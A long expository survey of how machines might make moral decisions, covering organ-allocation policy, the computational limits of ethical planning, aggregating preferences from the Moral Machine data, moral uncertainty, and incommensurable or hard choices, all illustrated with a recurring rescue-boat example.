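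The researchers therefore tried many values. They compared hundreds of versions of the policies on total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and other results (Wang 2025, *AI Agents and Hard Choices*). They plotted the trade-offs and identified the Pareto-optimal policies, but left the choice among these to the policy community. The plots cannot show whether that choice is hard in the philosophical sense, because one Pareto-optimal policy may still be much better than another.

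Better predictions can also save lives under the same geographical rules. Bertsimas and colleagues tested a machine-learning score that predicts which patients will die or become too ill for a transplant within three months. In their simulations under the regional rules then in force, replacing the existing urgency score with this one reduced deaths by an average of 418 a year.

According to *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists*, the US transplant network adopted new liver rules in February 2020. The rules replaced regional boundaries with circles around the donor hospital, one of the seven kinds of approach in the simulations. In a Carnegie Mellon University summary, researchers on a later study argue that these circles reduced efficiency and that policy makers should instead equalise the ratio of donors to waiting patients across regions. Simulations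 can identify Pareto-optimal policies only among those that somebody has thought to include.

For lungs, researchers worked directly with the committee responsible. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, describes a weighted score that includes urgency, expected survival after a transplant, and the distance between hospitals. Committees had previously tested policies by trial and error in a slow simulator, and the rules for kidneys took a decade to develop. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to approximate the simulator, so the committee could explore trade-offs almost immediately. The committee took some of its weights from points the researchers' analysis had identified as critical. The United States has used the resulting policy since March 2023. The researchers' simulations suggest it could prevent 62 deaths a year on the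 waiting list, and independent simulations suggest 87.

### Too many plans to check

Even with an agreed objective, there may be too many plans to examine. If a planner chooses among *a* actions at each of *n* steps, there are *a*ⁿ possible plans. Ten actions at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ plans, and a computer checking a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years to check them all.

Bellman's method can greatly reduce the work, because many sequences of actions lead to the same state and the planner needs to value each state only once. But each group is either waiting or not, so every added group doubles the number of states. With 30 groups, there are over a billion combinations, even before counting the boats' positions.

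Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) surveys how quickly such problems grow for several moral theories. He starts with a utilitarian who can ask an oracle for the value of any action. Choosing the best single action is easy, since twice as many actions take about twice as long to compare. Choosing the best combination is much harder, because the value of two actions together may differ from the sum of their separate values. Four actions have 15 possible combinations, or 64 if their order matters, and 30 actions have more than a billion even when order doesn't matter.

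Without an oracle, the planner must also work out what would cause what. Stenseke illustrates this with a trolley problem in which a public holiday, rain, staffing and stressed operators all affect the chance of a runaway trolley. A network of eight such variables is manageable, but calculating exact probabilities in large networks is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every case of such a problem. Approximating the probabilities is also NP-hard in general. Stenseke concludes that a perfect moral machine is impossible.

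People have the same difficulty. Nobody compares a billion combinations of actions before deciding what to do, so these results don't show that people have an advantage over machines. If people can only be obliged to do what they are able to do, the results also count against any moral theory that requires people to always find the best possible plan.

The results also apply to the worst cases, and real problems often have structure that makes them easier. For example, the calculation is fast if each event in a network depends only on the one before. The university in the exam example did not need a perfect timetable, and the lung committee could use an approximate model of its simulator. Some optimisation methods can prove how close a plan is to the best one, so people can decide whether to keep searching.

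How good an approximation has to be depends on the case. A planner that guarantees a result within 10% of the highest possible expected number of lives saved could choose either North or South, because 1.8 is exactly 10% less than 2.0. Simplifying the problem is also risky. If engineers leave some causes out of a network to make it manageable, the planner may calculate probabilities quickly but get them wrong. If they leave out the fishing boat in the harbour, the planner will never find the plan that could save both groups.

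### The halting argument

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that some machines cannot even guarantee that they will reach a decision. Some programs run forever, and the argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop (the halting problem).

Passamonti applies Turing's result to machines that learn their moral principles from examples of human behaviour. In his example, a military drone is about to destroy enemy aircraft when civilians gather beside them. The drone must decide whether to abort in a way that is consistent with its commitments to destroy military targets, minimise harm to civilians and obey international law. But it might calculate forever while continuing towards the target. Passamonti considers adding a "Moral Checking Machine" to predict whether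 the drone will reach a decision, but by Turing's result no such machine can work in every case. He concludes that the drone is not a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances.

The obvious reply is to give the drone a time limit and a default action, such as aborting the strike unless it finishes a new assessment within two seconds. Passamonti partly anticipates this when he says that a machine is not acting morally if it merely continues an earlier action because it cannot finish its calculations. But the default can be a different action. In this case, the designers would have decided in advance that uncertainty about civilians should stop the attack.

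Turing's result rules out a single test that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but engineers can often prove that a particular program will. A planner that scores a fixed list of trajectories and picks the best one will always finish. The same is true of many systems that learn from data, because an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each output.

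It is also unclear whether people pass Passamonti's test. He says that a human operator would always decide, even if only to continue, but people sometimes freeze or argue until it is too late. If a person who carries on because time has run out counts as having decided, a drone that follows a sensible default seems to count too. One could answer that only the person understands what is at stake, but that would be a different argument, one that doesn't depend on the halting problem.

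Choosing the default can still be hard. Aborting is a cautious default for the drone, but leaving the rescue boat in the harbour would save nobody. The coordinator would do better with a planner that keeps the best plan it has found so far and sends the boat out to follow it when time runs out.

### Consequences that nobody can foresee

More computing power does not help if there is no evidence to work with. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. A hundred generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Saving or killing someone usually changes who will exist in the distant future, and those people's actions have further effects, so we can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences. Lenman argued that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we have almost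 no idea which acts are right.

One reply is that the unknown effects cancel out in expected value. The coordinator has no reason to think a future tyrant is more likely to descend from someone in South than from someone in North, so this possibility should not affect her choice. Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for such cases in *Cluelessness* (2016), though Lenman had doubted that ignorance justifies treating the possibilities as equally likely.

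Greaves thought other cases are harder, because there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Suppose that if the coordinator breaks her promise, people in future wrecks may be less willing to wait where rescuers can find them, but may also buy better equipment because they no longer count on a boat. If her evidence shows only that the overall effect is between one life lost and one saved, South's total is between 1.0 and 3.0 expected lives, compared with 1.8 for North. These effects do not cancel out, and choosing the midpoint would be a guess.

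A machine that can compare a million plans may still be unable to tell which of two plans is better over the next thousand years. Limiting the search time does not solve this problem, because the missing evidence would not appear even with more searching. People can't predict such long-term effects any better than machines can, so this is no reason to prefer a human decision.

Designers can remove the problem from the calculation by setting the discount factor, γ, below 1. If γ is 0.95 per year, a life saved in 200 years has less than 1/25,000 of the weight of a life saved today, so distant consequences hardly affect the plan. Discounting may be a practical way to base the plan mostly on consequences the planner can predict, but it treats future lives as less valuable when the real problem is that we know less about them.

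Lenman took his argument as a reason to reject consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine which acts are right. A coordinator who goes North only because she promised to does not need to predict the next thousand years. But most people who care about promises also think saving lives matters. Greaves pointed out that anyone who gives consequences some weight faces a version of the same problem.

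## Where the machine's values come from

So far in the rescue case, an imaginary designer has picked a number for how much the promise to North is worth. Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on one person's opinion by learning values from many people's choices. Others have studied how to combine conflicting rankings, or how a machine could assign probabilities to several moral theories.

### Forty million choices about a car

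The best-known collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, which will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, report 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The scenarios differed in nine factors, including the number of people in each group, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

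Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When the two groups differed in age, they spared the younger one about three times out of four. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. They also spared executives more often than homeless people, a pattern few designers would want to copy.

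The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their preferences. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which is mostly Latin American. The Southern cluster also had a strong preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. A carmaker that fitted one set of weights to all the data could produce a compromise that suits no country in particular.

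Popular preferences can also conflict with official ones. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed prohibiting self-driving cars from choosing between victims based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues don't think governments have to follow the public, but they warn of a backlash when a car first kills children it could have spared.

The visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. The scenarios also made every death certain, whereas a planner like Geisslinger's deals mostly with small risks. The visitors' answers are therefore not direct evidence of how much extra risk to a passenger people would accept to protect a cyclist.

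### From clicks to a decision rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned these data into a working system in four steps:

1. **Collect choices.** They used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors, whom they call voters.
2. **Learn each voter's weights.** The model describes each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls in it, and scores it by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. It then finds the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely.
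3. **Average the weights.** A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the researchers combine them in advance.
4. **Choose.** The car scores each available option with the average weights and takes the highest.

The second step allows for the fact that people are not perfectly consistent. If *x* and *z* are the lists of features of two outcomes and β is the voter's list of weights, then

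P(voter chooses x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing *x*, and a difference of 1 gives about 84%.

Averaging voters' weights can give a different result from holding a vote. Suppose that two voters score South above North by 1 and 0.5 points, and a third scores North above South by 3. Their chances of choosing South are 84%, 69% and 0.1%, so South would narrowly win a vote, with 51% on average. But the average score favours North by half a point. The third voter outweighs the other two because her weights are large. In this model, large weights can mean that someone answers very consistently, so a voter who cares just as much but answers less consistently would have less influence.

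Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a simulated vote among the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The two picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This is good evidence that averaging is an acceptable substitute for the vote, but it doesn't show that the individual models vote as the real people would. The researchers had only about 14 comparisons per person. In a separate test with artificial voters, models trained on 30 comparisons per voter picked the correct winner 84.3% of the time.

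More comparisons from better-informed people can help. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

Averaging may also be unfair to minorities. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton analysed a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. Even when everyone answered honestly, the minority won a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population. If people exaggerated to get their way, either there was no stable outcome or the majority won every dispute.

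### Does agreement make an answer right?

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a system built from many people's judgements could be morally better than any one of them, because combining their views may cancel out individual mistakes. This works for mistakes that point in different directions, as when one visitor misreads a picture and another clicks too fast, but averaging preserves prejudices that most people share.

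LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using such surveys to test whether a machine acts ethically is a category mistake. If most people would spare the younger group, a car that does so matches what most people would do, which is different from doing the right thing. He thinks this also misunderstands the purpose of dilemmas. Philosophers change one detail at a time until their judgement changes, then ask why that detail made a difference. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 while discussing abortion, and never meant it as a test with correct answers.

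LaCroix also claims that dilemmas have no right answers by design. That seems too strong, since a case can be deliberately difficult and still have an answer. But his objection doesn't depend on this claim. Without an agreed list of correct answers, a high score shows only that the machine's answers match those of the people surveyed. He allows that dilemmas could be used to check a machine if we had established that, say, utilitarianism was correct.

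Someone who doesn't believe in objective moral facts may reply that social acceptability is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts this, but complains that researchers often present a measure of opinion as a measure of ethics. The complaint is only partly fair to Noothigattu and colleagues, who say openly that they combine opinions because nobody has agreed on the true principles. Still, readers could easily misunderstand a report that an ethical decision system is 98.2% accurate. A different defence is that a fair vote might justify using its result even if the result is not correct.

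Companies have their own reasons to prefer popular answers. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) gives the example of a car that can save five pedestrians by swerving into a barrier, which would kill its passenger. Even if swerving is right, people may not want to buy a car that would do it.

### Reasoning that does not fit the weights

Even a machine meant only to reflect what people think could misrepresent them if they don't reason by adding up weighted features. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, compared three pairs of patients and explained their choices. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, number of dependents, time on the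 waiting list and past serious crimes.

Some participants gave patients points, much as a weighted sum does. But half of the 20 used thresholds or other rules that a simple sum cannot express. For example, some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Suppose such a person gives four points to any patient with children. A model that adds two points per child would score a patient with one child too low and a patient with three too high. Other participants counted dependents only if they were young, so the weight of one feature depended on another.

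People can also care about the same feature for different reasons. Some participants held past smoking or drinking against a patient because it suggested that the patient would not look after the kidney, while others thought the patient was to blame for the illness. A model fitted only to their choices might give this history the same weight for both groups. If a new treatment meant that smokers did as well as everyone else, the first group would no longer have a reason to count smoking against them, but the second group still would. The model would not show which weights to change.

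Four participants changed their minds about a feature during the interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work afterwards should not matter, then started using them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their judgements. It isn't obvious whether a model should learn the opinion someone starts with or the one they reach after discussion, though the second seems closer to their considered view.

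A more flexible model, such as a neural network, could fit thresholds and interactions but would be harder to inspect. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining rules with points and adding short interviews to surveys. Their study is small, and the reasons people give may not be the real causes of their choices. The study still gives good reason to doubt that weighted sums describe how people reason about kidneys, but it does not show how often a weighted-sum model would pick a different patient.

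### When rankings conflict

A perfect model of every person would still leave their disagreements. Suppose that three officers advise the coordinator, who can send the boat North, send it South, or draw lots with the odds that give all seven people the same chance of survival:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who puts the promise first and then the number of lives | North | South | Lots |
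| Ben, who counts only expected lives (2.0, 1.94 and 1.8) | South | Lots | North |
| Carl, who puts equal chances first and then the promise | Lots | North | South |

Ana and Carl prefer North to South. Ana and Ben prefer South to drawing lots. Ben and Carl prefer drawing lots to North. Each majority is two to one, and together the majorities form a cycle, although no officer's own ranking does. If the officers vote on two plans and then put the winner against the third, the result depends on which two they vote on first. Drawing lots wins if they start with North against South, while North wins if they start with South against drawing lots.

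In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two. Arrow's theorem says that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works whatever rankings people have.
- **A consistent result:** the group ranking is complete and transitive, so it has no gaps or circles.
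- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- **Independence:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **No dictator:** there is nobody whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

Every escape from the theorem gives up one of the conditions, or uses more information than rankings:

| Escape | What it gives up | The three officers |
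|---|---|---|
| Use majority voting only where opinions fit along a line | Unrestricted domain | It does not apply, since each plan is somebody's last choice |
| Rank one plan above another only if everyone agrees | A complete group ranking | No plan is ruled out |
| Give points for each place in a ranking | Independence | All three plans tie |
| Let one person decide | The ban on dictators | That person's first choice wins |
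| Add up scores that show how strongly people feel | The use of rankings alone | It depends on the scores |

The first escape works when, for example, people are choosing a speed limit and everyone likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite. Majority voting then produces no circles if the number of voters is odd. But moral disagreements often have several dimensions, as the officers' did with promises, numbers and fairness. Discussion may help a little. Christian List and colleagues reported in 2013 that people's rankings tended to fit along a line better after deliberation. Keswani and colleagues recommend citizens' assemblies, where selected people discuss a policy before agreeing on it.

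The Borda count gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. With five options, a voter's first choice gets four points, the second gets three, and so on down to zero. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which half the voters rank the options x, u, v, y, w and the other half y, w, x, u, v. Counting one voter of each kind, x wins with six points to y's five. If u and v become unavailable, y wins with three points to x's two, although no one has changed their mind about x and y. A car that used this rule could change its choice between two paths because a third path, which it would not have taken anyway, was blocked.

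Their own system avoids such reversals because its average weights give every option a score that doesn't depend on the alternatives. It therefore takes the last escape in the table, which requires assuming that one person's scores are comparable with another's. Neither people's clicks nor von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can establish this.

Voters can also try to manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this sometimes works under any voting rule that picks a single winner and lets at least three options win, unless one voter always decides the result. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends Noothigattu's method to a version based on majority preference, but leaves manipulation for future research. Manipulation would be a serious problem for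 a public website whose results controlled real cars.

### Dividing belief among moral theories

So far the disagreement has been between people, but the coordinator may also be unsure herself. She might have 60% belief in a theory that counts only expected lives and 40% in one that favours keeping the promise. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. One response is to treat it like uncertainty about the weather and choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, an approach that William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for theories whose values are comparable. The formula is

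EC(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ CWᵢ(a),

where pᵢ is the belief in theory *i* and CWᵢ(a) is how good a choice option *a* is according to that theory.

The first theory puts South ahead by 0.2. If the second puts North ahead by *d* on the same scale, North has the higher expected choiceworthiness when

0.4 × d > 0.6 × 0.2,

which means when *d* is more than 0.3. If *d* is 0.5, for instance, North wins by 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. The coordinator should then keep her promise even though she thinks it more likely that she ought to break it, because more would be at stake if she were wrong.

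### The missing common scale

The calculation depends on the phrase "on the same scale". Suppose the second theory also cares about saving lives and treats keeping the promise as worth one life. If a life counts for 1 unit, as in the first theory, then North scores 1.8 + 1 = 2.8 and South scores 2.0. The difference is 0.8, so North wins overall. But we could also have the second theory give a life and a promise 0.1 units each, in which case the difference is only 0.08 and South wins.

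These two versions of the second theory give identical advice in every possible case, including every gamble, so nothing in that advice tells us which to use. One might insist that a life matters equally in both theories and set the scale that way. That is reasonable for these two, which differ only about promises. It is less helpful for a theory based on rights or virtues that does not give lives a numerical value at all. This resembles the problem of comparing one person's utilities with another's, except that the theories are not people and we cannot ask them how strongly they feel. (It is also different from being unable to compare two options under a single theory.)

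A theory with very high stakes can also determine the decision, even if the coordinator gives it little belief. Suppose the coordinator puts 99% belief in counting lives and 1% in a theory under which breaking a promise is as bad as 1,000 deaths. The second theory adds about 10 units to North, while South leads by only about 0.2 under the first. North would win even if there were 25 people in South. If breaking the promise is infinitely bad under the second theory, any belief in it above zero is enough for North to win. If abandoning South is also infinitely bad under another theory, the formula gives no answer.

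Giving some weight to unlikely but serious wrongs seems sensible, just as people insure against unlikely fires. But nothing limits how large the claimed stakes can be, so a designer who wanted a particular result could get it by adding an extreme theory to the list and giving it a tiny probability.

### Other ways to act under moral uncertainty

The simplest alternative is to follow the theory one believes most, which here means going South. This avoids comparing theories, but the result depends on how we count them. If the 60% belief in counting lives is split evenly between two versions of that theory, the promise theory becomes the most believed, at 40%, and the boat goes North. Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, because both versions still recommend South, but neither method takes the stakes into account.

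Another approach rescales the theories so that each has the same variance, a measure of how far its scores spread out across the options. This stops a theory with extreme scores from dominating the result. With only two options, though, the difference between their scores becomes the same size for every theory, so the option favored by theories with the greater total belief always wins, and the boat goes South. The result can also depend on which options are included when measuring the variance.

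For theories that only rank options, MacAskill proposed the Borda count, with each theory's points weighted by the degree of belief in that theory. As with the officers' votes, adding or removing an option that nobody would choose can change the winner.

In 2009 Nick Bostrom described work with Ord on a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to how strongly one believes it. The delegates bargain over many decisions. Those who care about promises might give way when hundreds of lives are at stake, in return for support when the options differ by only 0.2 lives. No theory can win just because it assigns enormous stakes to a decision, since its number of delegates is fixed. But the result depends on the bargaining and voting rules, which someone has to choose.

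### Moral uncertainty in machines

Kyle Bogosian argued in 2017 that engineers should build moral uncertainty into machines because people disagree so much about ethics. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tried this in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), using simple simulated worlds that included versions of the trolley problem. One of their methods gives each theory a limited number of votes to be distributed over a series of decisions, somewhat like the delegates in a parliament. The other compares the theories after equalising their variances. Uncertainty helped restrain the extreme behaviour a single theory could produce, but neither method had all the properties the researchers wanted.

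These experiments take the degree of belief in each theory as given, but a real machine needs a source for it. In 2021, Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus proposed finding groups of people with similar moral preferences in survey data and using the relative size of each group as the machine's degree of belief. If 40% of people favour promises, the machine would give the promise theory a 40% degree of belief. This is practical, but LaCroix's objection applies again, because the share of people who accept a theory is not the probability that it is true.

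Rohit Dubey, Damian Dailisan and Sachit Mahajan (2025) had a language model assess actions from five moral perspectives, including consequentialist, deontological and care ethics. Their system combined the assessments into a reward for training another AI system. This saves designers from writing the moral part of the reward by hand, but they still choose which perspectives to include and how to combine them. The assessments also depend on what the language model learned in training.

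## Choices between values that share no common scale

Someone who is certain which moral theory is right can still be unable to choose. Suppose the rescue coordinator is certain that saving lives and keeping promises both matter, and she knows the exact odds of each rescue. After thinking it over, she prefers neither North nor South. This may be because the two options are equally good, in which case she may as well toss a coin, and there is a way to check whether they are.

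### The small-improvement test

If the wind drops and South's chance of rescue rises from 40% to 42%, an attempt there would save 2.1 people on average instead of 2.0. The coordinator agrees that this makes South a better option, but she still prefers neither South nor North.

If North and South had been equally good, anything better than South would also have been better than North. But she did not judge the improved South to be better than North, so for her the original options were not equal. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal, which violates the completeness axiom.

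She can still weigh lives against promises in some cases. At a 90% chance, South would offer 4.5 expected lives, and she would send the boat there without hesitation. In the 2026 version of *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang points out that incommensurability is a relation between particular options, not between the values behind them. It also has little to do with how much is at stake. One of his examples is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture.

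Ruth Chang uses "incommensurable" differently in *Hard Choices* (2017), to describe values that no common unit can measure. She notes that this alone does not make a choice hard. No unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each add to a person's life, but the achievement clearly adds more.

### What makes the choice hard

The test does not reveal why the coordinator has no preference. Philosophers have proposed four main explanations, and each gives her different advice:

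| Explanation | How North and South compare | What she should do | May she toss a coin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal, but she cannot tell | Look for evidence, then follow her best estimate | Yes, if her evidence favours neither |
| Vagueness (John Broome) | It is indeterminate which is better | Make "better" more precise in any reasonable way | Yes |
| Incomparability (Joseph Raz) | No comparison between them holds | Choose either, for a reason that supports it | Yes |
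| Parity (Ruth Chang) | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | Commit herself to one, or drift into one | Not because of how they compare, though a lack of time might justify it |

Ignorance can explain her reaction to the small improvement. Even with all the facts about boats and weather, she may not know how much a promise is worth. If she thinks it is worth between 0.1 and 0.5 lives, she will value North at between 1.9 and 2.3 lives, and she still can't tell which option is better after an extra 0.1 lives is added to South. On this view, the test reveals the limits of her knowledge, and the options could still be equal.

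Chang replies with a case in which people can hardly be ignorant. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to them right now. They find neither tastier, even after whipped cream improves the pie. They have no hidden fact to discover, so at least some hard choices are not due to ignorance, and Chang suggests that many others have the same structure. The case is good evidence about matters of taste but weaker evidence about the coordinator's choice, because the coordinator lacks the special authority over how much a promise matters that people have over what tastes better to them.

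Broome explains such cases by arguing that "better" is vague. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, describe his example of comparing Stonehenge with a long row of churches, ordered by how impressive they are. Some churches are more impressive than Stonehenge and some are less, but for those in between it is indeterminate whether they are more impressive. We can order versions of South in the same way, with chances of rescue from 0% to 100%. North is clearly better than South at one end and clearly worse at the other, but nobody can name the exact percentage at which the answer becomes unclear. Vague words like "bald" also lack an exact point at which it becomes unclear whether they apply, which supports Broome's explanation.

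Chang objects that people cannot settle a hard choice by tightening a definition, because the choice is not a question about words. Defenders of vagueness can reply that where people draw a vague line may matter a great deal, as with the line between a child and an adult in criminal law. But if so, a coin toss is no longer obviously an acceptable way to draw it.

Raz thought some options cannot be compared at all. According to Chang, he held that choosing between them can still be rational, and that merely wanting one of them can justify choosing it. Someone who cannot compare a pear with a banana may take the pear because they want it. Chang argues that if wanting the pear matters, it should have counted from the start, which would have made the pear the better option. If it does not matter, the person has switched to a different question. She thinks reason cannot guide a choice between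 incomparable options, so people can only "plump" for one. Raz could reply that she asks too much, because a rational choice needs only a reason in its favour and no overall reason against it. By that standard, the coordinator can rationally go North because of the promise or South because of the numbers.

Chang also argues that hard cases are comparable. It is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. But Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer, so it must be possible to compare him with composers. Similarly, North is clearly better than South if South's chance of rescue is only 1%. In an earlier paper, *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argued that one small improvement of a single kind cannot make two comparable things incomparable. If so, we could raise South's chance one percentage point at a time to 40%,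 and the options would stay comparable throughout. Critics have noticed that this resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, where adding one grain never seems to turn something into a heap, although adding enough grains does.

### Parity and commitment

If the options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal, there must be a fourth way to compare, which Chang calls parity. She explains it by asking whether the difference between two options favours one of them, and whether it has any size:

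| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is its size greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

Options can be on a par when they are very different in kind but in the same "neighbourhood" of value overall. For example, two student essays that both deserve a B are sometimes on a par. Parity is not transitive. The improved South is on a par with North, and North is on a par with the original South, but the improved South is better than the original.

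A difference with a size but no direction is hard to imagine. Chang thinks this is only because people picture values as quantities like weight, and that we should not assume justice or beauty works that way. She may be right, but her opponents can accept everything the coordinator says about North and South and explain it by vagueness, without adding a new relation.

The most distinctive part of Chang's theory is her advice about what to do when the reasons the world gives us are on a par. A person can then commit to some feature of one option and, by this act of will, create a new reason to choose it. For example, a student torn between philosophy and law might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which gives her most reason to become a philosopher. Another student with the same options might commit to the financial security of law. Neither has made a mistake, and their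 choices help to make them the people they are.

Unlike a promise, a commitment does not need anyone else's acceptance, and the person who makes it can withdraw it at any time. People cannot give themselves a reason to murder by committing to it, because they can create reasons only within the limits set by their given reasons. Chang also considers it rational not to commit at all, as when someone "drifts" into law because it would please their parents, without committing to any feature of the career.

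Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that how the options compare never justifies tossing a coin in a hard choice, but always justifies it under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness. This seems to allow coin tosses too readily under uncertainty, since a coordinator whose best estimate favours South has a reason to go there. It also seems strict about parity, because if drifting is rational, it is not clear why tossing a coin is so much worse.

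Commitment makes most sense when people are choosing how to live their own lives. The people in South could fairly ask why the coordinator's decision to stand for promise-keeping should affect whether they drown. Drawing lots might be easier to justify to both groups, because the outcome would not depend on what she wanted to stand for.

### Why a weighted sum never finds a choice hard

A planner that gives every plan a single number must always rank one of two plans higher or rank them equally. If it values the promise at 0.2 lives, North and South tie at 2.0 when South's chance of success is 40%, and the planner chooses South once that chance rises to 40.1%. A tie at 42% would require valuing the promise at 0.3 lives. No single value produces a tie at both 40% and 42%, so none can represent the coordinator, who has no preference between the plans in either case.

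Wang argues that machines that work by optimising cannot identify incommensurable options, and calls this the Identification Problem. Listing the Pareto-optimal options does not solve this. A bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges are both Pareto-optimal, whether a customer prefers one, is indifferent, or finds the two incommensurable.

He gives three reasons why this matters. One is that designers may have no correct weight to put into the machine. Suppose all experts were certain that lives and promises both matter and that several ways of trading them off are permissible. A planner with one precise weight would still misrepresent what they believe, even though there would be no disagreement or uncertainty to resolve.

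Wang's second reason is trust. If Sartre's student had found his choice easy, we might think something was wrong with him, and Wang suggests we may feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard. This is the weakest of his reasons. He admits that people have long relied on ordinary computer programs that could not identify hard choices, though he thinks the problem grows as machines take on more general tasks with less supervision.

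People's choices are unreliable evidence of their values. Someone who picks one option over another may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it only after deliberating. The Moral Machine has the same problem because its visitors had to click on one outcome. If a visitor finds two outcomes incommensurable and clicks at random, the voting model of Noothigattu and colleagues would tend to give them nearly equal scores.

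Machine learning needs an objective function, and Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that no such function can represent options that are on a par. He concludes that hard choices are beyond AI, however advanced it becomes. He also doubts that machines can learn people's values just by observing their behaviour. People partly form their preferences as they choose, so there may be no complete set of preferences to learn before the choice.

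Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and is supposed to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied three conditions: men and women with the same score should be equally likely to be suitable, suitable men should have the same average score as suitable women, and unsuitable men should have the same average score as unsuitable women. They proved that, except in special cases, no algorithm can satisfy all three. Goodman concludes that these ideas of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one.

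Kleinberg's result shows only that designers must give something up. One definition of fairness might still be better than the others for a particular job. Goodman has good reason to want people to make the decision, since they will have to live with the consequences, but that reason would apply even if the choice were not hard.

### Do language models recognise hard choices?

A chatbot asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona may well answer that the choice is hard and explain what each city offers. Wang accepts that his argument about optimisers may not apply here, because a language model predicts text instead of scoring real options. But he thinks that for the same reason the model is not really choosing, only imitating someone who is, and that it has no objective of its own, such as saving money or enjoying good seafood. He takes the same view of models that can act on their answers.

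Lacking a personal stake cannot disqualify language models as decision-makers, because a self-driving car has no stake in arriving either, and Wang counts its planner as a decision-maker. He can reply that the planner has a formula that represents the options, while nothing similar is easy to find inside a language model. Still, if a model's answer launches a rescue boat, it matters whether the model can distinguish a hard choice from an easy one, whatever we call the process.

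Wang argues that even if language models make choices, no study has shown that they can identify incommensurable options. Economists who test models for rationality assume that a model always prefers one option or is indifferent. Studies of ethical dilemmas are about conflicts between principles, which can also occur in easy choices. Finding that a model is evenly split is not enough either, since a 50% probability for each option could equally mean that the model treats them as equal or is uncertain.

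Wang concludes that behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. He may be too pessimistic about distinguishing it from equality. Researchers could improve one option slightly, as the wind improved South's chances, and ask the model again. If the model stayed evenly split, that would be some evidence that it had not treated the options as equal, though it might still be uncertain.

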